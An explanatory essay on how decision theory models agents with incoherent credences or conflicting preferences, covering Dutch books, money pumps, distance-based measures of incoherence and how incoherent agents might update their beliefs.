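# Modelling agents with inconsistent beliefs or motivations in decision theory

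## What is an inconsistent agent?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires affect its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually an individual person. The standard theory describes an agent using degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and a ranking of options on a single scale of value. The agent chooses the option that is best given both. An inconsistent agent cannot be described this way, because its beliefs conflict with each other or its preferences do.

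By that standard nearly everyone is inconsistent. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple example in which someone offers a stranger £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the stranger already accepts, so the laws of probability require the stranger to be certain of it, yet hardly anyone would be confident of it in time.

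An agent can be foolish or mistaken without being inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate or its beliefs reasonable. For example, someone who cares only about collecting bottle tops may be perfectly consistent.

### Credences, preferences and expected utility

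A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, and incoherent if they do not:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every claim A;
- P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not";
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

It follows that credence in rain and credence in no rain must sum to 1.

The standard rule for changing credences when evidence arrives is conditionalization, which sets the new credence in a claim equal to the old credence in it given the evidence. That is, P_new(A) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E), provided that P_old(E) is above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps, which a small example can illustrate. Before opening the curtains, an agent has credence 0.3 in rain with dark clouds, 0.1 in rain without them, 0.2 in a dry day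 with dark clouds and 0.4 in a dry day without. When it sees dark clouds, its credence in the two possibilities without them drops to zero. The other two credences sum to 0.5, so the agent divides each by 0.5 and gets 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for a dry day. Its credence in rain has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. The ratio between the two remaining possibilities is still 3 to 2. Preserving this ratio is central to the rule, because the dark clouds fit both possibilities and so give no reason to shift weight from one to the other.

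Decision theory also has axioms for preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. With finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) have no utility function, because no numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

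Such numbers record only the order of the options, so theorists use lotteries to measure strength of preference. For example, someone might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and be indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then Bangkok's value is 3/4.

The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the agent's credences as weights:

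EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected utility of eating a mushroom that is probably a delicacy (credence 0.8, utility +1) but may be a death cap (credence 0.2, utility −100). The result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Going hungry has utility −1 whichever kind it is, so the agent should not eat the mushroom even though it is probably delicious.

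In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, is that if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth, independence, is that mixing the same third prize, with the same probability, into two options leaves their order unchanged. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives credences as well as utilities from preferences among acts with uncertain outcomes. If an agent violates one of the four axioms, no utility function will make it an expected-utility maximiser, so modelling it requires adding something to the theory or removing something from it.

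### The Dutch book and the money pump

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 in no rain. These credences are incoherent because they sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Suppose also that the agent will buy or sell a bet that returns $1 if a claim is true, at a price in dollars equal to its credence in the claim. A bookmaker sells it one bet on rain and one on no rain, for $1.20 in all. Exactly one of the bets returns $1, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could buy both bets from the agent for 80 cents, and the agent would again lose 20 cents.

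A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent is open to a Dutch book if, and (with some restrictions on the bets) only if, their betting prices break the axioms of probability.

The agent need not suffer the loss, since it can decline to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse the trades and give it a sure gain. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the idea of a sure loss in 1926, seems to have thought the fault was that the agent's choices depend on how the options are presented. The two rain bets together guarantee $1, but the agent will pay $1.20 for them separately and presumably no more than $1 for them as a package. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency. It does not cover every case, since someone who is less than certain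 of Fermat's Last Theorem is incoherent without giving the same thing two different values. Some cases are also worse than others (credences of 0.6 and 0.6 look worse than 0.51 and 0.51), which is why some philosophers measure degrees of incoherence.

The argument also has a gap, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Brian Hedden. The usual calculation for treating 60 cents as a fair price for the bet on rain is 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.4 × $0.60 = 0, which uses 0.4 as the credence in no rain. But this agent's credence in no rain is 0.6, which changes the result to −$0.12, so the agent should turn the bet down. The step from credences to prices therefore assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove. The Dutch book reveals a fault in the credences combined with a way of pricing bets, and it is less clear that the credences alone are to blame.

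Cyclic preferences lead to a similar loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a professor bargaining with a dean in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs her only a little salary, but she prefers C to A because the difference in pay between them is large. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She then holds A again but has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the trades.

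A professor who foresees the whole sequence can escape this version. She knows she would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave her with A minus the money. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let her keep A for a small fee and end the talks. If she refuses, he will offer B, and if she refuses that, he will offer C. At the last stage she would take C over A, so at the second she would take B, which she prefers to C. At the first stage she is therefore choosing between B and A minus a small fee. She prefers the latter, so her foresight leads her to pay for a contract she already held. Like the Dutch book, this is a criticism of the structure of her preferences, so it does not matter whether such a dean is likely to turn up.

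### Where the inconsistency can lie

Inconsistency takes other forms besides incoherent credences and cyclic preferences. Beliefs need not come in degrees, and outright beliefs can also be inconsistent. Someone may believe that the meeting is on Tuesday, that Tuesday is the 4th, and that the meeting is on the 5th, though there is no possible world in which all three are true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains, an inconsistent set of claims entails every claim. A model that includes all the consequences of the agent's beliefs will therefore have the agent believing everything, so it can't be used to predict which day the agent will arrive for the meeting.

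Preferences held at one time can also clash without running in a circle. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, a draw from 100 tickets settles the prize. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. Under expected utility, the first preference implies

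0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second implies the reverse. The pair breaks independence.

Other conflicts arise between an agent's preferences at different times. Before he sails past the sirens, Ulysses ranks getting home unbound first, getting home tied to the mast second, and staying on the island last. He predicts that once he hears the singing he will want to stay. His rankings before and during the singing may each be complete and transitive, yet they conflict. He has the crew tie him up, accepting his second choice because he expects that he would stay if left unbound.

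An agent's preferences or beliefs can also conflict between contexts. A buyer might prefer car A to B for speed, B to C for safety, and C to A for looks, so no single ranking fits all three preferences. Beliefs can vary in the same way if a person relies on one coherent body of belief (a fragment) at work and another at home.

Whether these choices are inconsistent depends partly on how one describes the options. If regret makes winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 a different outcome from simply winning nothing, then Allais's subjects break no axiom. But redescribing outcomes in this way could make any choices consistent. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That seems right, but it means that calling an agent inconsistent requires a view about what the agent may reasonably care about, as well as formal axioms.

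### Why a gap is not a clash

An agent can also depart from the standard theory by having too few preferences. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses a person who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and judges neither to be at least as good as the other. Her preferences are incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a small cut in the lawyer's salary would make her prefer the clarinet career, but with incomplete preferences she may still be unable to rank the two.

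Some economists take a preference to be only a disposition to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete, because the agent always ends up choosing something. But if a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, as most philosophers hold, there is no reason to expect an agent to have a judgement about every pair of options.

Incomplete preferences can still be consistent. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, gives the exact condition. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no chain of "at least as good as" judgements that includes a strict preference leads from an option back to itself. Preferences meet this condition exactly when the missing comparisons can be filled in to produce a complete and transitive ranking. The would-be clarinettist's preferences meet it, since she could rank either career first. Cyclic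 preferences do not, because adding comparisons cannot remove the cycle.

She can still lose money without going against any preference, by swapping the law career for the clarinet and later the clarinet for the law career at a lower salary. But her preferences don't require her to make either swap, whereas the professor's preferences required her to pay. Gustafsson still thinks that gaps are irrational. In the first step of his argument, he claims that the two swaps together are clearly a mistake. The second swap can't be at fault, because by then the better-paid law career is gone and she has no preference between the remaining options. So the first must be at fault, even if she would in fact have stayed with the clarinet.

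Many theorists deny that rationality requires complete preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts Savage among them, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which an agent with gaps in its preferences never follows a course that foreseeably leaves it worse off. Gaps do cause a problem elsewhere in the theory. It seems plausible that anyone who prefers one lottery to another should prefer at least one prize in the first to at least one prize in the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Even if gaps are a fault, an agent with no other fault has no conflicting preferences, so it does not count as inconsistent in the sense that matters here.

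### Two kinds of model, and what they are for

An approximate-Bayesian model treats an inconsistent agent as a single expected-utility maximiser, with one set of credences and one utility function, whose inconsistency comes from noise, bias or limited access to its own states. Some shortfall from the ideal is to be expected, because full credences about just fifty logically independent claims would in general require a probability for each of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of truth and falsity, or about 1.1 quadrillion numbers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports arguments that several quirks of human perception and choice come from the shortcuts the brain uses to approximate such calculations, and suggests that habits may likewise be a way to get close to the best choice with little computation.

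A several-selves model divides the agent into two or more parts, each with consistent aims. These parts are called selves, or "subagents" in the AI alignment literature, and the agent behaves inconsistently when they take turns, bargain or compete. The selves may exist at different times, as when the Ulysses who gives the order to the crew plays against the Ulysses who will hear the sirens, or at the same time, like the members of a committee. Unlike a self, a fragment need not have any aims.

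Which kind of model is better may depend on its purpose. Predicting what the agent will do and explaining why it does it both belong to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) calls the descriptive side of the subject, while judging whether the agent is rational belongs to the normative side. A fourth purpose is to find out what the agent wants, which anyone who hopes to advise it or act on its behalf must attempt. Choices are an imperfect guide to what an agent wants, even when the agent is consistent. Bradley points out that a person who takes a banana when an apple is available has shown only that her preferences allowed the banana, and they may have allowed the apple too. Inconsistency makes the problem worse. Either kind of model can predict that Ulysses will ask for the ropes and later beg the crew to untie him. The crew should ignore the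 begging if it is a distortion of what he wants, but if it comes from a self with aims of its own, ignoring it favours one self over another.

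## How far can an agent be from coherent beliefs?

The axioms of probability only classify credences as coherent or incoherent, so calling an agent approximately Bayesian means little without a separate measure of how close it is to the ideal.

"Approximately coherent" could mean that an agent's credences are coherent once a few bad ones are set aside. On that reading, someone who overestimates everything by a thousandth counts as far from coherent, because hardly any part of their opinion is exactly coherent. In the book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues for measuring numerical distance from coherence instead. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of the book, finds her argument convincing.

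If a language can express arithmetic, no computer program can give probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction. The forum post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* therefore considers credences that approach a coherent limit as the agent spends more time computing. At any moment some Dutch book would work against such an agent, but the hope is that each one eventually stops working.

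### The distance to the nearest coherent credences

Suppose an agent has credences in n claims, and write them as a list c = (c₁, …, cₙ). De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, define the agent's degree of incoherence as the distance from this list to the nearest coherent one:

I(c) = min d(c, c*), over all coherent lists c*

There are three common choices for the distance d:

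- Manhattan distance adds up the differences: Σ |cᵢ − cᵢ*|.
- Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: √Σ (cᵢ − cᵢ*)².
- Chebyshev distance is the largest single difference: max |cᵢ − cᵢ*|.

The agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would be coherent if its credences had the form (p, 1 − p). The nearest such pair is (0.5, 0.5) by both Euclidean distance, at √0.02 or about 0.14, and Chebyshev distance, at 0.1. By Manhattan distance, (0.5, 0.5) is 0.2 away, but (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) are equally near, because the credences must fall by 0.2 in total and any division of that reduction between them gives the same distance.

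### Putting losses on a common scale

One could instead measure incoherence by how much money a bookmaker can take from the agent, but that amount depends on the size of the bets. The rain agent is certain to lose 20 cents with $1 bets and $200 with $1,000 bets, though its credences are the same. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets. The agent's rate of incoherence is the highest ratio that any set of bets can produce.

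This leaves open what counts as the size. For a single bet it could be the stake (the prize that the bet pays), the most the agent could lose, or the most the bookmaker could lose. For several bets together it could be the largest of these amounts or their sum. The rain agent gets a different rate on each of the six scales:

| Size of a single bet | Sure loss ÷ largest size | Sure loss ÷ sum of sizes |
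|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Most the agent could lose | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Most the bookmaker could lose | 0.50 | 0.25 |

There is a good reason to divide an agent's guaranteed loss by the stake rather than by the most it could lose. Suppose an agent has credence 0.01 in a contradiction and pays one cent for a $1 bet on it. It will certainly lose the cent, which is also the most it could lose, so the ratio of the two is 1. An agent with credence 0.9 would lose 90 cents, and its ratio would also be 1. Dividing by the stake instead gives 0.01 and 0.9, which is much more sensible. De Bona and Staffel choose stakes partly because the alternatives have trouble with tautologies and contradictions.

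The limit on stakes also determines which distance the betting measure matches. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that when no stake is above $1, the greatest sure loss in dollars equals the Manhattan distance to the nearest coherent credences. When the stakes must sum to $1, it equals the Chebyshev distance. The rain agent's greatest sure loss is $0.20 under the first limit and $0.10 under the second, matching distances of 0.2 and 0.1.

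The first half of the proof for the Manhattan case is short, and shows that the agent's guaranteed loss can't exceed the Manhattan distance. Let c be the agent's credences and c* the nearest coherent ones. If the agent traded at prices c*, no set of bets could guarantee a loss, so in at least one outcome the agent would break even or better. Moving the prices from c* to c costs the agent at most |cᵢ − cᵢ*| on each bet with a stake of up to $1. In that outcome, the agent therefore loses at most the sum of these differences, which is the Manhattan distance. The second half shows that a bookmaker can always extract the full amount. De Bona and Finger prove this using the theory of linear programming, in which finding the worst bets and finding the nearest coherent credences are two forms of the same problem. The result holds for unconditional credences, while conditional ones need a modified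 distance.

Schervish and colleagues apply their measure to a common habit in statistics, that of testing every hypothesis at the 5 per cent level however precise the data are. Suppose a statistician must decide from one measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the 5 per cent test is the best choice only for someone whose prior credence in 0 is 0.7586. If the standard deviation is 2, it is the best choice only for someone whose prior credence is 0.6676. But the precision of the instrument is no evidence about the quantity, so the two credences should be equal. Dividing by the sum of what the statistician could lose on each bet, the greatest rate of incoherence is

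(0.7586 − 0.6676) / (1 − 0.6676 + 0.7586) ≈ 0.083,

which is half the rain agent's rate on the same scale.

An agent can be highly incoherent without being foolish. Suppose the stranger who has ten seconds to factorise 82,717 has a credence of 0.01 that it equals 181 × 457. If we count arithmetic as true in every possible world, the only coherent credence is 1, so the stranger's degree of incoherence is 0.99. Yet 0.01 might be a sensible guess for someone with no time to calculate. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) take up Savage's challenge of how to represent uncertainty like this, which an agent can reduce just by thinking or computing. They propose using rates of incoherence as a guide.

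### Does it help to be a little less incoherent?

If nobody can be fully coherent, is there any point in getting closer? Staffel's strategy is to identify a benefit of coherence and then show that agents get more of it as they become more coherent. One candidate is immunity from sure loss. Another is accuracy, and the argument from accuracy does not depend on betting.

A standard measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score. Count a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0, take the difference between each credence and the truth, square the differences and add them up. Lower scores are better. The rain agent's score if it rains is

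(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52,

and if it stays dry the score is the same, because the two credences are equal. With credences of 0.55 and 0.55 the score is 0.2025 + 0.3025 = 0.505 in either case, and with 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.50. So moving straight towards the nearest coherent pair makes the agent more accurate at every step, whatever the weather does. Over the same steps the greatest sure loss on $1 stakes falls from 20 cents to 10 cents to nothing.

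A graph of the two credences shows why, with the point (1, 0) standing for rain and (0, 1) for no rain. The Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's credences to the point for the actual weather, and the coherent pairs make up the straight line between the two points. A step directly towards that line brings the agent closer to both ends of it. With more claims, the line becomes a solid with a corner for each possibility, and a step towards the nearest point of the solid brings the agent closer to every corner. De Bona and Staffel show that this kind of argument extends to other strictly proper scores. A score is strictly proper if an agent with coherent credences always expects those credences to score better than any others.

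Whether a move to coherence is certain to improve accuracy depends on its direction. If the rain agent moves to (0.6, 0.4) instead, the new pair is also coherent and just as close by Manhattan distance. Its Brier score falls from 0.52 to 0.32 if it rains, but rises to 0.72 if it stays dry. Only coherent pairs with a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 have a lower Brier score than (0.6, 0.6) whether or not it rains.

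The argument so far compares an agent with a slightly improved version of itself, but we often want to compare two different agents. Suppose Ada has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, while Ben has 0.9 and 0.5. Ben's degree of incoherence is 0.4 by Manhattan distance, twice Ada's. But if it rains, Ben's Brier score is 0.26 and Ada's is 0.52. Ada is less incoherent but not certain to be more accurate, so the argument doesn't establish that her credences are better than Ben's.

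One reply is to compare how much accuracy each of them passes up. Whatever happens, Ada would improve her score by 0.02 by moving to (0.5, 0.5), and Ben would improve his by 0.08 by moving to (0.7, 0.3). These are the largest improvements either could be sure of, and they equal the squared Euclidean distances to the nearest coherent pairs. In general, if the measure of distance is the one that corresponds to the score, an agent's degree of incoherence equals the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy that it passes up, so comparing agents' degrees of incoherence also compares these gains.

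The reply still needs the premise that it is worse to pass up more guaranteed accuracy. This is plausible for choices in general, since turning down a certain gain of 90 seems worse than turning down a certain gain of 1. But it doesn't make Ada's credences better overall. If the chance of rain is 0.9, Ben's expected score is 0.34 and Ada's is 0.52, where lower is better. Ben passes up more guaranteed accuracy than Ada, but his credences are still more accurate in expectation because he started with a better idea of the weather.

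### Incoherent credences that guide choices well

Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, raises a related objection to the practical side of Staffel's case. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. By Euclidean distance the nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5). Now he has to choose between two acts:

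| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Act F | 3 | 4 |
| Act G | −1 | 6 |

If Joshua uses his credence in heads, F has an expected utility of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 and G has 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6, so he picks G. Given the known chances, that is the right choice. If he first raises his credence in heads to 0.5, F has 3.5 and G has 2.5, so he picks F. His credence in tails does not improve enough to make up for this, since it would have to exceed 2/3 for G to have the higher expected utility. Moving to the nearest coherent credences removes the threat of a Dutch book but makes Joshua's choice worse.

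Konek also compares slightly incoherent credences of 0.2 and 0.794 with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5. On $1 stakes, a bookmaker could take a sure 0.6 cents from someone with the incoherent pair. But each credence in that pair is closer to the true chance than 0.5 is. Whenever Joshua chooses between two acts whose results depend on the coin, using either credence will lead him to an act with at least as high an expected utility, by the true chances, as the act he would choose using 0.5. Konek concludes that vulnerability to Dutch books is a sign that some other credences would guide action better, but that the size of the loss is a poor measure of how well the agent's credences guide action.

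This objection can be partly answered. Staffel does not advise everyone to adopt the nearest coherent credences, as Konek acknowledges, and Joshua has evidence that should decide which way he moves. Nor does Manhattan distance favour (0.5, 0.5), since the true chances (0.2, 0.8) are equally close to where he starts. Going halfway to (0.5, 0.5) gives him 0.35 and 0.35, while going halfway to the chances gives him 0.2 and 0.5. Either move halves his greatest sure loss, from 60 cents to 30. By the known chances, the expected Brier score is 0.545 for the first move and 0.41 for the second, where lower is better. Joshua can therefore reduce his incoherence while following his evidence. However, none of this helps with the comparison between 0.794 and 0.5, and there the objection seems to me correct in substance, because a coherent conspiracy theorist is safe from every Dutch book but may still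 choose terribly.

Konek proposes measuring directly how well credences guide action. For any credence and any choice between two acts, he calculates how far the recommended act falls short of the better one. In Joshua's case, G falls short by 4 if the coin lands heads, and F falls short by 2 if it lands tails. Konek averages these shortfalls over all possible choices between two acts, weighting each choice by how likely the agent is to face it, and proves that this average is a strictly proper score. So for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that guide action better on average, however the facts turn out.

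Konek shows that a single step can be certain to improve both accuracy and guidance, provided that the scores used to measure them are similar enough. The Brier score is similar enough to both the logarithmic and the spherical score, but those two are not similar enough to each other. For an agent with credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, any step that is sure to improve one of these two scores may worsen the other. Konek proves the result only for a single claim and its negation, and leaves open why an agent's two scores should be similar.

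### What a single number hides

Two imaginary people, Cara and Dan, have credences in ten logically independent claims and their negations. Cara has credence 0.51 in every claim and every negation. Dan is coherent about nine of the claims, but has credence 0.6 in the tenth and 0.6 in its negation.

| Distance | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Euclidean | 0.045 | 0.141 |
| Chebyshev | 0.01 | 0.1 |

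By Manhattan distance, Cara and Dan are equally incoherent, and a bookmaker limited to $1 stakes could take 20 cents from either. But they call for different models. A coherent agent with a little noise in every answer would be a good model of Cara, while a model of Dan needs no noise on nine subjects and a separate explanation for the tenth. Chebyshev distance separates them, but it measures only the worst error. De Bona and Staffel point out that, on the matching betting measure, an agent with credence 0 in a single tautology gets a score that no improvement elsewhere can change.

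Manhattan distance also grows with the number of claims. If Cara had the same small excess on 1,000 independent claims, her degree of incoherence would be 20, while someone whose only error was assigning credence 0 to one tautology would score 1. The measure is therefore best used to compare credences in the same set of claims.

One might hope to supplement the number with a list of the places where the incoherence lies. An obvious method is to look for the smallest sets of credences that are incoherent together, and to treat every credence outside those sets as innocent. De Bona and Finger show why this can fail. Suppose an agent has these credences:

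- 0.51 in "A and B";
- 0.5 in "A and not B";
- 0.8 in A.

The top two credences sum to more than 1, so they are incoherent. The credence in A is compatible with each of them alone, so by this method it is innocent, and dropping it should leave the degree of incoherence unchanged. If 0.51 is gradually lowered to 0.5, the top two become coherent and their degree of incoherence shrinks to zero. But they now require a credence of 1 in A, and the agent's is 0.8, so the three credences are still incoherent. So no measure can give zero to all and only coherent credences, change smoothly as the credences change, and ignore every credence that is innocent by this method. Manhattan distance does not meet the last condition. For the original credences, it is 0.01 for the top two and 0.21 for all three.

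The measured degree of incoherence also depends on when and where a researcher asks about the agent's credences. Suppose someone has credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain at work, but 0.3 and 0.7 at home. Each pair is coherent. A researcher who asked about rain at work and about no rain at home would record 0.9 and 0.7, and would calculate a degree of incoherence of 0.6. The researcher would get the same figure for someone who held both credences at once.

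Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, shows that when an incoherent agent applies Bayesian updating, its credences can become more or less incoherent depending on which evidence it happens to receive. If two agents start out equally incoherent and update in the same way, one may later look less rational only because it saw different data.

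## How should incoherent degrees of belief be updated?

Let B be the claim that a patient has an infection, and A the claim that antibiotics would help. Two doctors, Jane and Clara, have the same credences:

- 0.4 in A-and-B;
- 0.4 in not-A-and-B;
- 0.9 in B;
- 0.1 in not-B.

The first two should add up to the third but fall 0.1 short. A test then convinces both doctors that the patient has an infection. How confident should they now be that antibiotics would help?

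Conditionalization divides the credence in A-and-B by the credence in B, which gives 0.4/0.9 = 4/9 for A. The same calculation gives 4/9 for not-A, so the new credences sum to 8/9 and are still incoherent. If the doctors instead take the credence in B to be the sum of its two parts, they get 0.4/0.8 = 1/2 for A. If they work out not-A first and subtract it from 1, they get 5/9. All three methods would give a coherent agent the same answer, but they give Jane and Clara different answers, and conditionalization provides no reason to prefer one.

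The obvious remedy is to make the credences coherent and then conditionalize, but there is more than one way to make them coherent. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines an epidemiologist, Amira, with credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will come in a certain year and 0.1 that it will not. The nearest coherent pair by Euclidean distance is (0.7, 0.3), found by adding 0.2 to both credences. By generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure, the nearest pair is about (0.83, 0.17), found by multiplying both credences by the same factor.

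The two measures also lead to different updates. The agent who saw dark clouds was left with credences of 0.3 and 0.2, which conditionalization turned into 0.6 and 0.4. Minimizing Euclidean distance would instead have added the same amount to both, giving 0.55 and 0.45 and changing the ratio between them. Pettigrew counts such results against Euclidean distance, though he thinks it has other merits.

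Another response is to deny that the doctors are incoherent relative to the possibilities they recognise. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, use a framework in which an agent's credences need only fit those possibilities, even if logic excludes some of them. Suppose Jane has not noticed that antibiotics must either help with an infection or not, and she assigns 0.1 to an infection of some third kind. Her credences then add up. On learning B she has 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and when she later realises that there is no third kind, she rules it out and ends with 1/2 and 1/2. This is a good description of someone still working out the logic or the arithmetic, but not of a doctor who knows that there is no third kind and whose credences still don't add up.

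### From plans to bets

The best-known betting argument for conditionalization comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Take a coherent doctor with credences of 0.4 in A-and-B, 0.4 in not-A-and-B, 0.8 in B and 0.2 in not-B. Conditionalization requires a credence of 0.5 in A after learning B, but this doctor plans to adopt 0.4. Before the test, a bookmaker sells the doctor two bets:

- one that returns $1 if A-and-B is true, for 40 cents;
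- one that returns 40 cents if B is false, for 8 cents.

If there is no infection, the doctor gets back 40 of the 48 cents and so loses 8 cents. If the test shows an infection, the bookmaker buys a $1 bet on A from the doctor at the new price of 40 cents. This cancels the first bet, so the doctor again loses 8 cents. The bookmaker has to know the doctor's plan for updating in advance, and someone who plans to conditionalize but fails to do it is safe from this sure loss, so the argument supports a rule about plans.

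Jane and Clara face a sure loss whatever they plan, so the presence of a sure loss can't separate their good plans from their bad ones. De Bona and Staffel, whose work supplies the two agents' credences, therefore ask how much a plan adds to the loss. The bookmaker can offer the last bet at the outset and make it void if B is false. For betting purposes, a plan to have credence q in A after learning B is then the same as a conditional credence of q in A given B, and all the bets can be placed together.

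The argument also needs this condition for cases where the test is wrong. If the doctor becomes certain of an infection that isn't there and the last bet still stands, the outcome is a loss of 68 cents or a gain of 32 cents, depending on A. If the bet is void, the loss is 8 cents as before, as Staffel and De Bona explain in discussing an improvement by Michael Rescorla.

To measure the loss, write each credence or plan as a number qᵢ for a claim Aᵢ given Eᵢ. The degree of incoherence is

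I = min Σ |p(Aᵢ and Eᵢ) − qᵢ × p(Eᵢ)|, over all coherent p

For an ordinary credence, Eᵢ is a tautology and the term reduces to |p(Aᵢ) − qᵢ|, so without plans this is the Manhattan distance. With plans, it is still the greatest sure loss in dollars when no stake exceeds $1. De Bona and Staffel then define

plan incoherence = I(credences and plans) − I(credences alone)

This is never negative, since the bookmaker can always ignore the plans. An agent satisfies *tolerant conditionalization* if its plan incoherence is zero. For a coherent agent, that amounts to ordinary conditionalization.

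### Jane and Clara

Let x and y be coherent credences in A-and-B and in not-A-and-B. The coherent credence in B is then x + y, and the distance from the doctors' credences is

|x − 0.4| + |y − 0.4| + |x + y − 0.9| + |(1 − x − y) − 0.1|

The smallest possible value is 0.1, which requires x + y = 0.9 with x and y both at least 0.4. A bookmaker can take this 10 cents from either doctor by buying $1 bets on A-and-B and on not-A-and-B for 40 cents each and selling a $1 bet on B for 90 cents. The payouts cancel whether or not there is an infection.

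Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A if she learns B, and Clara plans to have 0.3. Planning to have credence q in A on learning B adds the term |x − q(x + y)| to the sum. For Jane, setting x = y = 0.45 makes the new term zero without raising the other terms, so her total stays at 0.1 and her plan incoherence is zero.

For Clara, the new term is zero only if x is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, a long way from 0.4. The best she can do is x = 0.4 and y = 0.5, which gives 0.1 + (0.4 − 0.27) = 0.23. Her plan incoherence is therefore 0.13. Three bets are enough to take the 23 cents:

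- Clara sells a $1 bet on not-A-and-B for 40 cents.
- She buys a bet that returns 70 cents if B is true, for 63 cents.
- If she learns B, she sells a $1 bet on A for 30 cents.

If B is false, she has received 40 cents and paid 63, so she loses 23 cents. If B is true, she has received 70 cents and paid 63, and the bet on B returns 70 cents. She then owes $1 on exactly one of the bets she sold, so she again loses 23 cents.

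Clara's plan would leave her coherent, with credences of 0.3 in A and 0.7 in not-A. But the plan is wrong given her old credences, which favoured neither kind of infection.

Because x can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5 when x + y = 0.9, every plan from 0.4/0.9 = 4/9 to 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 has zero plan incoherence. Below 4/9 the plan incoherence is 0.4 − 0.9q, so the measure also ranks bad plans. The permitted range is rather wide, though. A doctor who thought the two kinds of infection equally likely could plan a credence of 5/9 in A, although the test result gives no reason to favour A. The range is this wide because the Manhattan distance is the same whichever credence absorbs the missing 0.1. Euclidean distance would permit only a plan of 1/2.

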